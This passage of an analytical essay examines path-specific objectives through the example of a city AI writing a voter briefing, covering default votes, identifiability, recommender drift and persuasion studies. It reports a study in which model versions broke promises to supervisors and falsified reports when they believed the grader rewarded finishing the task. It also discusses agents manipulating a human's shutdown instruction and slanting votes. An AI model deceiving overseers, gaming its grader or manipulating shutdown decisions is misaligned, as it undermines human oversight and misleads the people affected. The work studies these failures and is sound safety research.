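In the city, a default based on the AI's own behaviour can allow more than one answer. Suppose residents can see the preparations and take them as a sign of competence, so that Roads has a 0.6 chance of winning if the AI prepares for Roads and a 0.3 chance if it prepares for Buses. An AI that expects to prepare for Roads uses 0.6 as its default and finds that preparing for Roads is best, while one that expects to prepare for Buses uses 0.3 and finds that preparing for Buses is best. Both choices satisfy Taylor and Olah's rule. The designer can get a single answer by setting the default from outside, for example to how the vote would go if the AI prepared for neither.

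*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes such an outside default, and a reply to it gives the main argument for using the AI's own behaviour. If the default is to act at random, and humans would never press the button on an AI that does so, the AI is confident that nobody will press it and doesn't check. This objection is serious when the AI's actual behaviour differs greatly from the default, but it matters less for the city's briefing, because an AI trained on the path-specific objective sends the neutral briefing anyway.

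### Setting the vote to every possible result

A designer can also avoid forecasting by calculating the score for each possible decision and adding the results. Causal indifference, described earlier, does this for a shutdown instruction. The post *Stop button* proposes a similar sum over two imagined worlds, one in which people try to press the button and one in which nobody does.

The same sum gives the city's AI 4 points for preparing for Roads and 3 for preparing for Buses, so the AI prepares for Roads. It would do so even if Roads had almost no chance of winning, because adding the two scores treats the mandates as equally likely. Equal weights may suit a shutdown button, which has to work however rarely people use it. For a vote, the designer would want to weight each mandate by its default chance, which still requires the forecast.

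*Stop button* also warns that the AI has a reason to watch people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button, but no reason to make sure that plans it has handed to others also stop. A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, concludes that the method may work for a single yes-or-no decision but scales badly to ongoing choices among several options, because real people, unlike the imagined ones, react to what the AI does.

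Any such design has to set the decision by intervention rather than only select cases where it went a certain way. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* gives the channel a fixed probability but still conditions on its value, and a later comment describes how an AI could exploit this by entering a lottery and pressing the shutdown button whenever it lost. Among the cases where nobody pressed the button, the AI would have won every time. The city's AI could similarly gamble with the transport budget and arrange for Buses to win whenever it lost the money. If the designer then averaged over the cases where Roads won and gave them a weight of 0.3, gambling would look excellent. Setting the vote to Roads breaks the link between the lost bet and the result, so the losses count in full.

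### Whether a vote without AI influence exists

The path-specific objective replaces only one AI's action with a default action, so other AIs may still influence the default vote. For example, residents may ask chatbots about bus lanes or read news that journalists wrote with AI. This weakens the idea that the default vote is what residents would want if left to themselves, though it does not restore the incentive to slant.

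Revel and Pénigaud doubt that any vote could show a group's real will. They argue that people's stated preferences depend on the options they think they have, on their culture and media, and on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion, while a public vote makes them answerable for their choice. The two can produce different results, and neither result is more truly the group's will. They think a procedure can reasonably represent a collective will, but that no collective will exists apart from a procedure.

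If they are right, the default vote is a reference point that someone has to choose. The city would have to specify who writes the neutral briefing, when it arrives and what kind of ballot follows. A briefing that both campaigns accept as fair seems a better basis than a search for opinions that nothing has influenced. Revel and Pénigaud point out that deliberative polls already work with a hypothetical public, since they estimate what people would think if they had better information and more time for discussion.

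Widespread use of AI also affects the data behind each method. A result from before residents used chatbots is free of chatbot influence but may be years out of date. Recent polls are more relevant, but they include the effects of earlier AI systems, perhaps including the city's own. Today's briefing cannot change last year's polls, so using them does not restore the incentive to slant the briefing. But if last year's AI slanted its briefing, this year's default includes the effects of that slant.

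A single company might also run both the briefing and the chatbots that residents consult. If it trains one model on the mandate's score for all of this work, replacing only the briefing still leaves the model rewarded for swaying residents in conversation. The designer would have to estimate the vote that would follow if the model also used a neutral default in all those conversations.

### Why experiments cannot always identify the score

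Even when everyone agrees on the default action, experiments may not be able to show what score the AI should get. They can in the original example, where the designer runs trials with neutral briefings to measure how often Roads wins by default, and trials with slanted briefings to measure how much slanting itself lowers the score. The designer then combines the two averages.

The difficulty arises when one document affects both the vote and the building costs. Suppose the AI commissions a survey of the city's streets, and the report goes to voters and builders. The report describes repairs as either cheap or expensive. Voters choose Roads if they read that repairs are cheap and Buses if they read that repairs are expensive. If Roads wins and the builders work from a report that describes repairs as cheap, they order too little material and the AI scores 7 instead of 10. If Buses wins, the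 AI scores 6 with either version of the report.

The AI can use a standard survey, which is the default, or a new kind that lowers its score by 1.5 points. To score the new survey, the designer needs two versions of the same report in one calculation. One is the report the new survey would produce, because the builders use it. The other is the report the standard survey would have produced, because it determines the default vote.

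Trials in many cities show that the standard survey says cheap in two thirds of them and the new survey in one third. But each city uses only one survey, so the trials do not show how the two reports go together. Suppose there are three equally common types of city. At least two explanations fit the trials:

| Type of city | Explanation A: standard report | Explanation A: new report | Explanation B: standard report | Explanation B: new report |
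|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expensive | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| 2 | cheap | expensive | cheap | expensive |
| 3 | cheap | expensive | expensive | expensive |

Under explanation A, the new survey scores 6, 10 and 10 in the three types of city, for an average of 7.17 after subtracting its cost. Under explanation B, it scores 7, 10 and 6, for an average of 6.17. The standard survey averages 6.67 under both explanations. The AI should therefore use the new survey if A is true and the standard one if B is true. But it can't learn which is true from any number of trials that use only one survey per city.

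The table adapts a pair of models from a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their theorem, mentioned earlier, covers models where each variable has its own independent source of chance. In such a model, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect of $X$ on $Y$ if and only if an uncut path leads from $X$ to some variable $W$, and both a cut path and an uncut path lead from $W$ to $Y$. They call $W$ a recanting witness because it has to respond to one value of $X$ along one path and a different value along the other. In the city, $W$ is the survey report. Farquhar and colleagues restate the condition with a stray "no", as if the problem occurred when there was no such variable, but their own example fits the correct version. In that example, $W$ is the robust part of the world one step after the action, which affects later rewards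 along kept arrows and the later delicate state along cut ones. For this reason, they say, experiments generally cannot identify the objective once it covers more than one time step.

In a medical example from Avin and colleagues, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness, and the researchers cannot answer the question from experiments. They can answer the same question about painkillers, because in the model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

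*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the same condition for people who affect one another's outcomes, as voters do. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) repeats that a recanting witness generally makes path-specific effects impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

### What simulation and added assumptions buy

Some assumptions are enough to settle the survey example. Avin and colleagues note that their result does not apply to linear models. If a report of "cheap" lowered the score by 3 points under both mandates, its effect would add to the vote's effect, and explanations A and B would both give the new survey 6.17.

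Another option is to assume that what happens under one action is independent of what would have happened under another. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes how an assumption of this kind makes certain nested potential responses identifiable. If the two survey reports were independent, both would be "cheap" in two ninths of cities, and the new survey would score 6.5, so the AI would use the standard one. Independence is hard to believe here, since both surveys cover the same streets. But the standard survey is still better as long as the two reports agree at least as often as they would by chance, because the new survey's score falls as they agree more often.

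Even with no assumption about how the reports are related, the trials show that the new survey's score is between 6.17 and 7.17. If 2.5 points were deducted for the survey instead of 1.5, the whole range would be below 6.67, and the designer could reject the survey without knowing which explanation was true.

Another way to remove the problem is to simulate the city. The designer can run the simulation with the standard survey, record the vote, and then run it again with the same random events and the new survey. This gives both reports for the same city, which Farquhar and colleagues rely on when they say that simulation makes the objective identifiable. But whoever writes the simulation has to decide how the two reports are related, and experimental data cannot show whether that choice is right. If it is wrong, the AI will still have no incentive to sway the vote, but it may choose the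 wrong survey.

The city might instead make the hypothetical case real. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about causal paths so that future randomised trials can test them. Here, the city could commission both surveys and give the standard report to voters and the new one to builders. After enough cities did this, the designer would know how often the reports agree. According to the paper, its approach and the nested calculation can give different answers when there is a recanting witness. Voters might, for example, behave differently if they heard that the builders had another report.

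### One election and many clicks

Designers can collect far more data from a recommender than from an election. A recommender makes many recommendations to each user and records the clicks immediately. Its designers can also show random posts to some users, watch how those users' tastes develop without the system's influence, then correct their forecast and try again.

The city gets one result a year. If the designer says that Roads has a 0.3 chance by default and Roads then wins, the forecast may still have been right. Even distinguishing a 0.3 chance from a 0.6 chance would take about fifteen votes, each held after a neutral briefing. The designer could conclude that the chance was 0.6 if Roads won at least eight of the fifteen, and 0.3 otherwise. That conclusion would be wrong about 5% of the time if the true chance was 0.3, and about 21% of the time if it was 0.6. Over fifteen years,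 the city and its residents would change too much for the early votes to be much use.

But one election contains many voters, so the city could send a neutral briefing to a random sample of residents and ask how they would vote. This would measure opinion in the current mood, which past elections cannot. With 1,000 residents, the estimated share for Roads would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is large compared with the 2.7 points that slanting adds. With 10,000 residents, the standard error would be about 0.5 points.

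The city would have to survey this sample before anyone else received the AI's briefing. Otherwise, residents who had read it could talk to people in the sample, and the estimated default would depend on what the AI had written. The AI would then again have a reason to slant its briefing, this time to change the default.

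## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

Suppose the city estimates the default vote well and scores the briefing by it, so the AI gains nothing when a resident changes sides. The briefing still reaches every voter, and some residents will vote differently because of it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained on their objective may still affect the delicate state systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. How much this matters depends on how stable residents' opinions are, meaning how well they withstand influence that nobody aimed at them.

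### A recommender that changes tastes without gaining from it

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated content recommender taken from work that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, it draws some users and the recommender picks an article type for each. The more a user likes that type, the more likely they are to click, and each click earns the recommender 1 point. Users who click become more loyal, so they come back more often. Users also become slightly more interested in any article type they are shown, whether or not they click.

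The simulation has 20 environments and a population of recommenders, each a small neural network that learns to predict what users will click. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This selection creates an incentive to change users' tastes, because a recommender whose users have become more predictable gets more clicks and is more likely to be copied. To remove this incentive, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the score used for selection as if users' preferences were at their default. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds.

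The researchers measured how far users' preferences had drifted from where they started. All three ways of setting the default slowed this drift, but none stopped it. Accuracy stayed about the same as the ordinary recommender's, so the extra drift that recommender caused had added little to its performance. Users' loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended, because the researchers had not treated loyalty as delicate.

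Preferences drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random and learned nothing, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations speed up this drift, and can narrow people's tastes, simply by showing them the same topics more often. With ten article types, a perfectly accurate recommender shows users their favourite type every time, compared with a tenth of the time for a random one.

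Krueger and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which led to the same problem. It moves the recommenders to new environments at every step, so that they benefit less from tastes they have shaped. This slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more.

The users' preferences in this simulation are unstable whatever default is chosen. This follows from an assumption about how users respond, so the experiment can't show whether real people's preferences are unstable too. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't say how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because they did not know how users' preferences ought to develop.

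They also describe a worse case, in which the content that most interests a user is also the content that would radicalise them. Something similar could happen in the city if the mandate that is easier to score well on is also easier to write about. A briefing can describe Roads with a number of streets and a photograph, but a fair account of Buses needs routes, timetables and staffing. Suppose the AI saves 0.2 points' worth of work by leaving the section on buses vague. The vague briefing then scores 7.4 under the path-specific objective and the full one 7.2, so the AI writes the vague one. If this moves 1 percentage point of support to Roads, Roads' chance of winning rises to about 0.49, as with the accidental shift earlier. The AI gains only the saved work, but the vote still moves towards the mandate it scores best on.

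### Knowledge as a stand-in for opinion

Armstrong and Gorman objected in 2021 that an agent may systematically influence a protected variable if that variable carries some of the same information as an unprotected one. Farquhar and colleagues connect this objection with stability.

One example is a mobile game that sells weapons and chooses each new player's first opponent. If a stronger opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may think the weapon decided the match and buy it. To remove the incentive to exploit this, the designer protects the player's ranking of the weapons by having the game score each match on what the player would have spent if that ranking had not changed.

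Suppose the shop sells a longsword and a flashier, more expensive mace that is no better. A player who loses to a longsword still ranks the two equally and buys the cheaper longsword, while a player who loses to a mace overrates it and buys a mace. But seeing the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with it, and the designer has not protected that knowledge.

| Opponent's weapon | Weapon the player learns to use | Player's ranking | Purchase |
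|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | longsword | equal | longsword |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | mace |
| Mace | mace | equal | never observed |

The path-specific score depends on the last row. If purchases depend on the ranking in the AI's model, the model predicts that this player would buy the longsword, so the AI gains nothing by choosing an opponent with a mace. If they depend on knowledge instead, it predicts that the player would buy the mace, and the AI behaves as if the ranking had no protection. Both models fit the observed cases perfectly.

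With enough data, a few players might match the last row, but they could be very unusual. One might have ignored which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on a few odd cases.

Everitt and colleagues agreed in reply that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still affect it as a side effect. They renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make it clearer that the concept captures the goals an agent pursues as a means to a better score. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

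The objection does not refute the proof, which assumes the designer uses the correct equations. An AI that attributes purchases to knowledge maximises a different score, which gives it an incentive to teach players about maces. But the player is misled either way, so the objection is serious for any designer who has to learn the equations from data.

Experiments can help here, unlike in the earlier example of the two street surveys. The designer could teach some players to use a mace in a practice room, without a defeat that made them overrate it, and then see what they bought. The designer could also protect players' knowledge in addition to their rankings. That would remove the gain under both models, but the AI would get no credit for teaching players anything.

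Voters' knowledge and opinions also tend to change together. Hewitt and colleagues cite research in which participants in deliberative polls learned more about the issues, and note that average opinions often shifted substantially too. A city would probably leave knowledge of the roadworks unprotected, because residents who know when a street will close can move their cars.

Suppose the designer protects residents' opinions and learns from other cities' records how opinions and knowledge affect the score. In those cities, slanted briefings consisted mostly of details about roadworks, so readers learned more about roadworks and also came to like them more.

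| Briefing | Knowledge of roadworks | Support for Roads | Average score before the cost of slanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | low | low | 7.2 |
| Slanted | high | high | 9.2 |
| Slanted, with opinions at their default | high | low | never observed |

A model that attributes the higher score to support gives 7.2 for the last row, or 6.7 after subtracting 0.5 for slanting. A model that attributes it to knowledge gives 9.2, or 8.7 after the same subtraction. With the second model, the AI slants the briefing just as it did under the ordinary score.

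The problem is much smaller if the designer holds the result of the vote at its default, rather than residents' opinions at theirs. The designer knows without consulting records that the AI scores 10 under Roads and 6 under Buses. But the problem returns if the score also counts protests after the vote, because the designer then has to separate the effect of what residents know from the effect of what they favour.

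### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Most experiments on AI persuasion are poor tests of the conjecture that political opinions are fairly stable, because researchers usually tell the model to persuade. Experiments without that instruction are more useful.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models instructed to argue for one side with the same models instructed only to stay on the topic and behave naturally. They first measured the positions of 43 models on political questions, then picked models with strongly conservative or strongly liberal positions on each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes). In the experiment, 1,523 Americans gave their view on one proposal for each topic, in most cases after a three-minute conversation with a model.

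Models that were not instructed to persuade had no detectable effect. The estimated shift was 0.2 percentage points away from the model's measured position. Instructing models to argue for a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

Only half of the natural conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position, compared with 60% of those where the model had a side to argue. This is the best evidence here for stability, but it tests only whether people move towards the positions a model gave in surveys. A model could still have moved people on some proposals in ways that its survey answers did not predict.

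The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that this does happen. They asked their six models only to act as discussion partners, yet 44% of the participants who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, an individual's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about US politics and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is presumably noise, since people do not answer the same question identically each time. But the match with deliberative polls appeared only among people who discussed the policies, not among those who chatted about travel. The effect was modest compared with that of models told to persuade.

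A briefing is more like a written text than a conversation. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's default instruction was to write as a historian and teacher, and its summaries were factually accurate. Readers of the default AI summaries gave answers on related issues that were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those of Wikipedia readers. When the researchers deliberately gave the summaries a liberal framing, the shift was 0.21 points.

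The default summaries had a small effect, which was not statistically significant among liberal, moderate or conservative readers taken separately. Wikipedia is also only one possible neutral default. But the study shows that accurate text can shift opinion through framing alone, without any instruction to persuade, and a city's briefing would most likely shift opinion in the same way.

AI can also change a debate by helping residents write to one another. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. Readers who did not know which paragraphs had involved AI saw its users as more opinionated and more competent. AI writing that distorted more also persuaded readers more. The writers objected to many of the distortions but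 still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

Röttger and colleagues could train away the distortions that writers disliked, but users then accepted the AI's text less often. An AI scored on how often people accept its suggestions would therefore have a reason to make residents' opinions look stronger than they are, even if the vote had no effect on its score.

Writing with AI can change the writer's own opinion too. In the two experiments of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the same article, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers,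 says that few people notice such influence. The researchers biased the tool on purpose, so the experiments show that an AI's bias can pass to its users, but not how often ordinary writing tools are biased.

### The case for small effects

Even deliberate persuasion may do little outside a survey. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, described earlier, quiet persuasion shifted views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up naturally when people talk about work and money.

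The rarity of the subject only partly explains the weak result. For people who heard the chatbot's arguments because of the group they were in, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for basic income heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, but their views did not shift more. Many of the arguments were brief remarks in a conversation about something else. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

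If deliberate quiet persuasion has so little effect, remarks that aren't meant to persuade probably have even less. People also rarely bring up voting. About 0.51% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the 2024 elections. They argue that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In a shorter version, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they give several reasons, including how hard it is to reach the intended audience and to persuade people at scale.

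These arguments apply less well to the city's briefing, which goes to every voter but competes with the campaigns' messages. It arrives when residents have to decide, and it carries the city's authority, so residents may be less suspicious of it than of a campaign leaflet.

### Small shifts that all voters share

A shift in opinion too small for an experiment to detect can still change the result of a close vote. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for models not instructed to persuade includes a shift of about 1.4 percentage points towards the model's position, if converted at the same rate as the study's main estimates. In the city, a shift of that size towards Roads would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to about 0.57. For eight weeks of quiet persuasion, the interval that Velez and colleagues report for the hypothetical ballot reaches 3.7 points, more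 than the 2.7 points that the slanted briefing adds.

Small effects on votes tend to cancel out unless they push voters in the same direction. Suppose a briefing changes the votes of 2,000 residents in an electorate of 100,000. If each change is equally likely to favour Roads or Buses, independently of the others, the net change will typically be about 45 votes, or less than 0.05 percentage points. If all 2,000 switch to Roads, its share rises by 2 points and its chance of winning rises from 0.3 to about 0.68.

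Influence from one AI is more likely to resemble the second case, because every resident reads the same text. Other AI systems might not offset this influence either. Hewitt and colleagues found little difference in how their six models changed opinions. The models differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many topics. Participants still rated some models as much more accurate or enjoyable than others.

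Aldahoul and colleagues also took 883 political questions people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five models from other companies. A panel of three AI judges rated more of each model's answers liberal than conservative, and the same was true of ChatGPT's original answers. The judges often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. The conjecture about stable beliefs depends on people facing influences in many directions, but a resident who checks the city's briefing with a chatbot may get a similar slant from both.

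Such a slant need not help the city's AI. If liberal answers tend to favour public transport, the default wording might help Buses and so lower the AI's ordinary score. That would be evidence that the AI was not steering the vote to raise its score, but supporters of Roads would still have reason to complain about the slant.

The conjecture therefore still seems more reasonable for long-standing disputes such as gun control than for a new local question like Roads or Buses.

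### What a trained AI pursues

Training can give an AI aims that its designers did not intend. An AI that writes briefings will probably have had a lot of other training first, and the path-specific score may not remove aims it picked up then.

One such aim is reward-seeking, which means doing whatever the model believes will score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work. A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

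The researchers train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies behave the same way, the model is not following either party. If each does what its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers use documents because a model that read the grader's preference in its instructions might not believe it or might recognise a test.

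They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
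|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw the documents, so it did not learn this from them. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and company leaders, the model's preference between them changed much less during training.

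In tests on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party, the method usually identified that party, but it was less reliable for a model trained to please users. The results for o3 show that a model's good conduct can depend on its beliefs about how it is scored, and that this dependence can grow during training. Those results cover coding tasks and two tests of honesty, on versions without safety training, so they do not show that a finished product would behave the same way in an election.

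A reward-seeking AI is in one way the ideal subject for a path-specific objective. If it believes that its score uses the default vote, it has no reason to slant the briefing. But if it suspects that the real vote will count, it may slant anyway. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to being scored by the real vote. Slanting gains it 1.5 points in that case and loses it 0.5 points otherwise, so its expected gain is

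$$1.5q - 0.5(1-q) = 2q - 0.5$$

The AI therefore slants if $q$ is above one quarter. Such a suspicion would be plausible, because the AI could infer that the city will judge the whole project by how well the mandate goes, or that a later round of training will use the ordinary score. The designer needs to give the AI the right score and also ensure that it has the right belief about that score.

An AI might instead have come to favour Roads for its own sake, because Roads was associated with high scores in its earlier training. Slanting raises the chance of a Roads win by 0.5 and lowers the path-specific score by half a point, so such an AI would slant if it valued a Roads win at more than 1 point. Further training on the path-specific score should weaken the habit, since slanted briefings would keep scoring half a point less. But if slanting took no extra work, both briefings would score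 7.2 and training would not favour the neutral one, so an AI that began with a habit of slanting could keep it indefinitely.

A neutral briefing during training would not show which kind of AI the city had. To find out, the city could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of the AI on invented documents. One copy would learn that its grader counts the real vote while the council wants the vote left alone, and the other would learn the reverse. The city could give the two copies' briefings to separate samples of residents and compare the residents' support for Roads. If the first copy's briefing won much more support, the AI's neutrality would depend on what it believed about its grader.

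## When the AI's useful work runs through the vote

Good briefings change votes too. The path-specific objective removes the AI's gain from any change in the vote, whether the AI caused it by slanting the facts or by explaining them. The AI's score for a briefing can then depend only on how much work the writing took.

### Why every briefing can get the same score

Suppose that every causal path from the AI's action to its score passes through the vote. This would be true of the city's briefing if every version of it took the same amount of work. Let $a$ be any action, $\bar a$ the default action, $V$ the vote, $U$ the score and $\varepsilon$ the chance events.

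1. Set the vote to some value $v$. This cuts the arrows into the vote, and with them every path from the action to the score. The action then makes no difference, so $U_{a,v}(\varepsilon) = U_{\bar a,v}(\varepsilon)$.
2. This is true for every value of $v$, including the default vote, $V_{\bar a}(\varepsilon)$. Therefore $U_{a,V_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) = U_{\bar a,V_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon)$.
3. The right side is the score when the AI takes the default action and the vote goes as it would after that action. That is simply the ordinary score of the default action:

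$$U_{a,V_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon) = U_{\bar a}(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

By Farquhar and colleagues' proposition, the left side is the path-specific score of $a$, up to a constant. All actions therefore get the same score as one another, whatever the electorate's mood, and the AI has no reason to do the work well rather than badly. The proof also works if the designer holds several variables at their defaults, as long as every path passes through at least one of them.

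The objective doesn't count anything the AI achieves through the vote, so it cannot reward good advice. If some paths avoid the vote, the AI ranks its actions only by their effects along those paths.

### The bridge that must close

Suppose the AI can also write a thorough briefing. The extra work lowers the AI's score by 1 point, and the briefing reveals that the city's main bridge must close. Roads would then win only in mood 1, so its chance of winning falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The closure makes better roads less useful to residents, but it does not change the AI's score under Roads, because that score counts resurfaced streets.

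| Briefing | Cost | Chance of Roads | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Slanted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

An AI with the ordinary score has a strong reason to hide the bad news about the bridge. Compared with the neutral briefing, the thorough one loses it 1 point for the extra work and another 0.8 through the vote, so it would leave the bridge out even if including it took no extra work. Only the extra work deters the path-specific AI, so a bonus of just over 1 point for thoroughness would lead it to choose the thorough briefing. An AI with the ordinary score would need more than 3.3 points to give up the slanted briefing for the thorough one.

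The city might make the thorough briefing the default, since it would like residents to vote with that information. The default vote would then be Roads in one mood out of ten, and the neutral, slanted and thorough briefings would score 6.4, 5.9 and 5.4. The AI would still write the neutral one, because the default only determines which vote goes into the calculation and leaves the AI free to choose any of the three briefings.

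The objective also gives the AI no reason to stick to the neutral briefing. Suppose it could send a single line naming the two options and the date of the vote, which would save 0.6 points' worth of work. With the original default, that line would score 7.8, more than any briefing in the table. The city would have to specify what a briefing must contain, and the AI would have no reason to include anything more.

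A better measure of success would not solve this. Suppose the city could measure exactly how much each mandate benefits residents, and that with the bridge closed, Roads is worth 2 points to them and Buses 9. An AI scored on residents' benefit, minus a deduction for its work, would get 6.9 for the neutral briefing and 7.3 for the thorough one, so it would tell residents about the bridge. Under the path-specific version of the same score, the thorough briefing would get only 5.9, so the AI would give the neutral one. A designer with such a measure would not need a path-specific objective, but the example shows that the AI neglects the bridge because the score ignores its influence on the vote, even when the score measures residents' benefit correctly.

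The neutral briefing can leave out the bridge without containing a false sentence, so checking it for errors would not reveal the omission. States United's *AI and Elections* reports a similar gap in existing products. Its researchers tested how Google's AI and ChatGPT answered voters' questions in late 2025 and early 2026. Between the two rounds, the error rates fell from 6.9% and 8.2% to zero, but accurate answers were still often incomplete. The tests show that an AI can become accurate without becoming thorough, but they don't show what a path-specific objective would do, because those systems did not have one.

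### What breaks a tie

If all three briefings took no effort to write, each would have a path-specific score of 7.2. The objective would then give the AI no reason to choose the thorough briefing over the slanted one, and its choice would depend on something else.

The AI's earlier training is the most likely reason it would mention the bridge. If that training had made it candid, it might do so out of habit, and the habit could persist just as a habit of slanting could. The city would in effect be relying on whatever character the AI already had.

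Chance can also break the tie. If the designer estimates the three scores by simulating 100 moods separately for each briefing, any two averages will typically differ by about a quarter of a point, and the AI may learn to prefer whichever briefing happened to get better moods. Using the same simulated moods for all three briefings would make the scores tie exactly.

A small leak from the real vote is more worrying because it always favours the same briefing. Suppose that, through some error, the score gives 1% weight to the real vote and 99% to the default vote. The slanted briefing then scores 7.22, the neutral one 7.20 and the thorough one about 7.19, so the AI chooses the slanted one. Any weight on the real vote is enough to make slanting worthwhile when briefings take no work, whereas the weight had to exceed 25% when slanting took half a point's worth of work.

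Carey and Everitt warn that causal indifference, the special case of a path-specific objective that covers shutdown instructions, gives an agent no reason to inform the human properly. In their example, a human is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to carry on, and if left alone will ask for whichever they want. Manipulating the human may prevent them from asking for a shutdown they want, but it also earns the agent some extra reward from another source. Because the agent ignores its influence on the instruction, any such reward, however small, is enough to make it manipulate the human. On average, this leaves the human worse off than if the agent had shut down.

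The agent in this example gains nothing from the changed instruction. It manipulates the human because its objective counts the small benefit and leaves out the harm, which runs through the human's decision. The city's AI would write a misleading briefing for the same reason if that saved it a little work.

### A project that voters will cancel

The objective can also damage work that doesn't involve informing anyone, because it makes the AI disregard how voters will react to what it does. Suppose Roads has won, and the AI has to choose between a large project and a modest one. Next year, residents will vote on whether to continue the roads programme. The large project is worth 20 points if they continue the programme and −5 if they cancel it. The modest project is worth 8 either way, because the AI can finish it before the vote.

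After the modest project, residents would continue the programme with probability 0.9. The large project would dig up the city centre for months, and once it had started they would continue the programme with a probability of only 0.1. With the modest project as the default action, the AI gets these scores:

| Vote used in the calculation | Large project | Modest project |
|---|---|---|
| Real vote | 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 | 8 |
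| Default vote | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5 | 8 |

The path-specific AI starts the large project, although the project's true expected value is −2.5. The AI may correctly predict that residents will probably cancel the programme, but its objective leaves out the cancellation because the AI's own action would cause it.

The AI's valuation of the project changes as soon as the work begins. Each decision has its own default, and at the next decision the city centre is already full of holes, so the default chance of continuing is now 0.1. The AI valued the project at 17.5 points when it started, but now values it at −2.5. If it could abandon the work at once and end with −2 points, it would, and the city would have paid for the digging and got nothing.

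The AI ignores only the reactions that its own choice would provoke, so it still accounts for opposition it did not cause. Suppose a budget crisis had already reduced the chance of continuing after a modest project from 0.9 to 0.4. The large project would then score 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5, and the AI would choose the modest one.

A commenter on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* asks for an AI that responds to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens, and points out that the post's rule does not achieve this.

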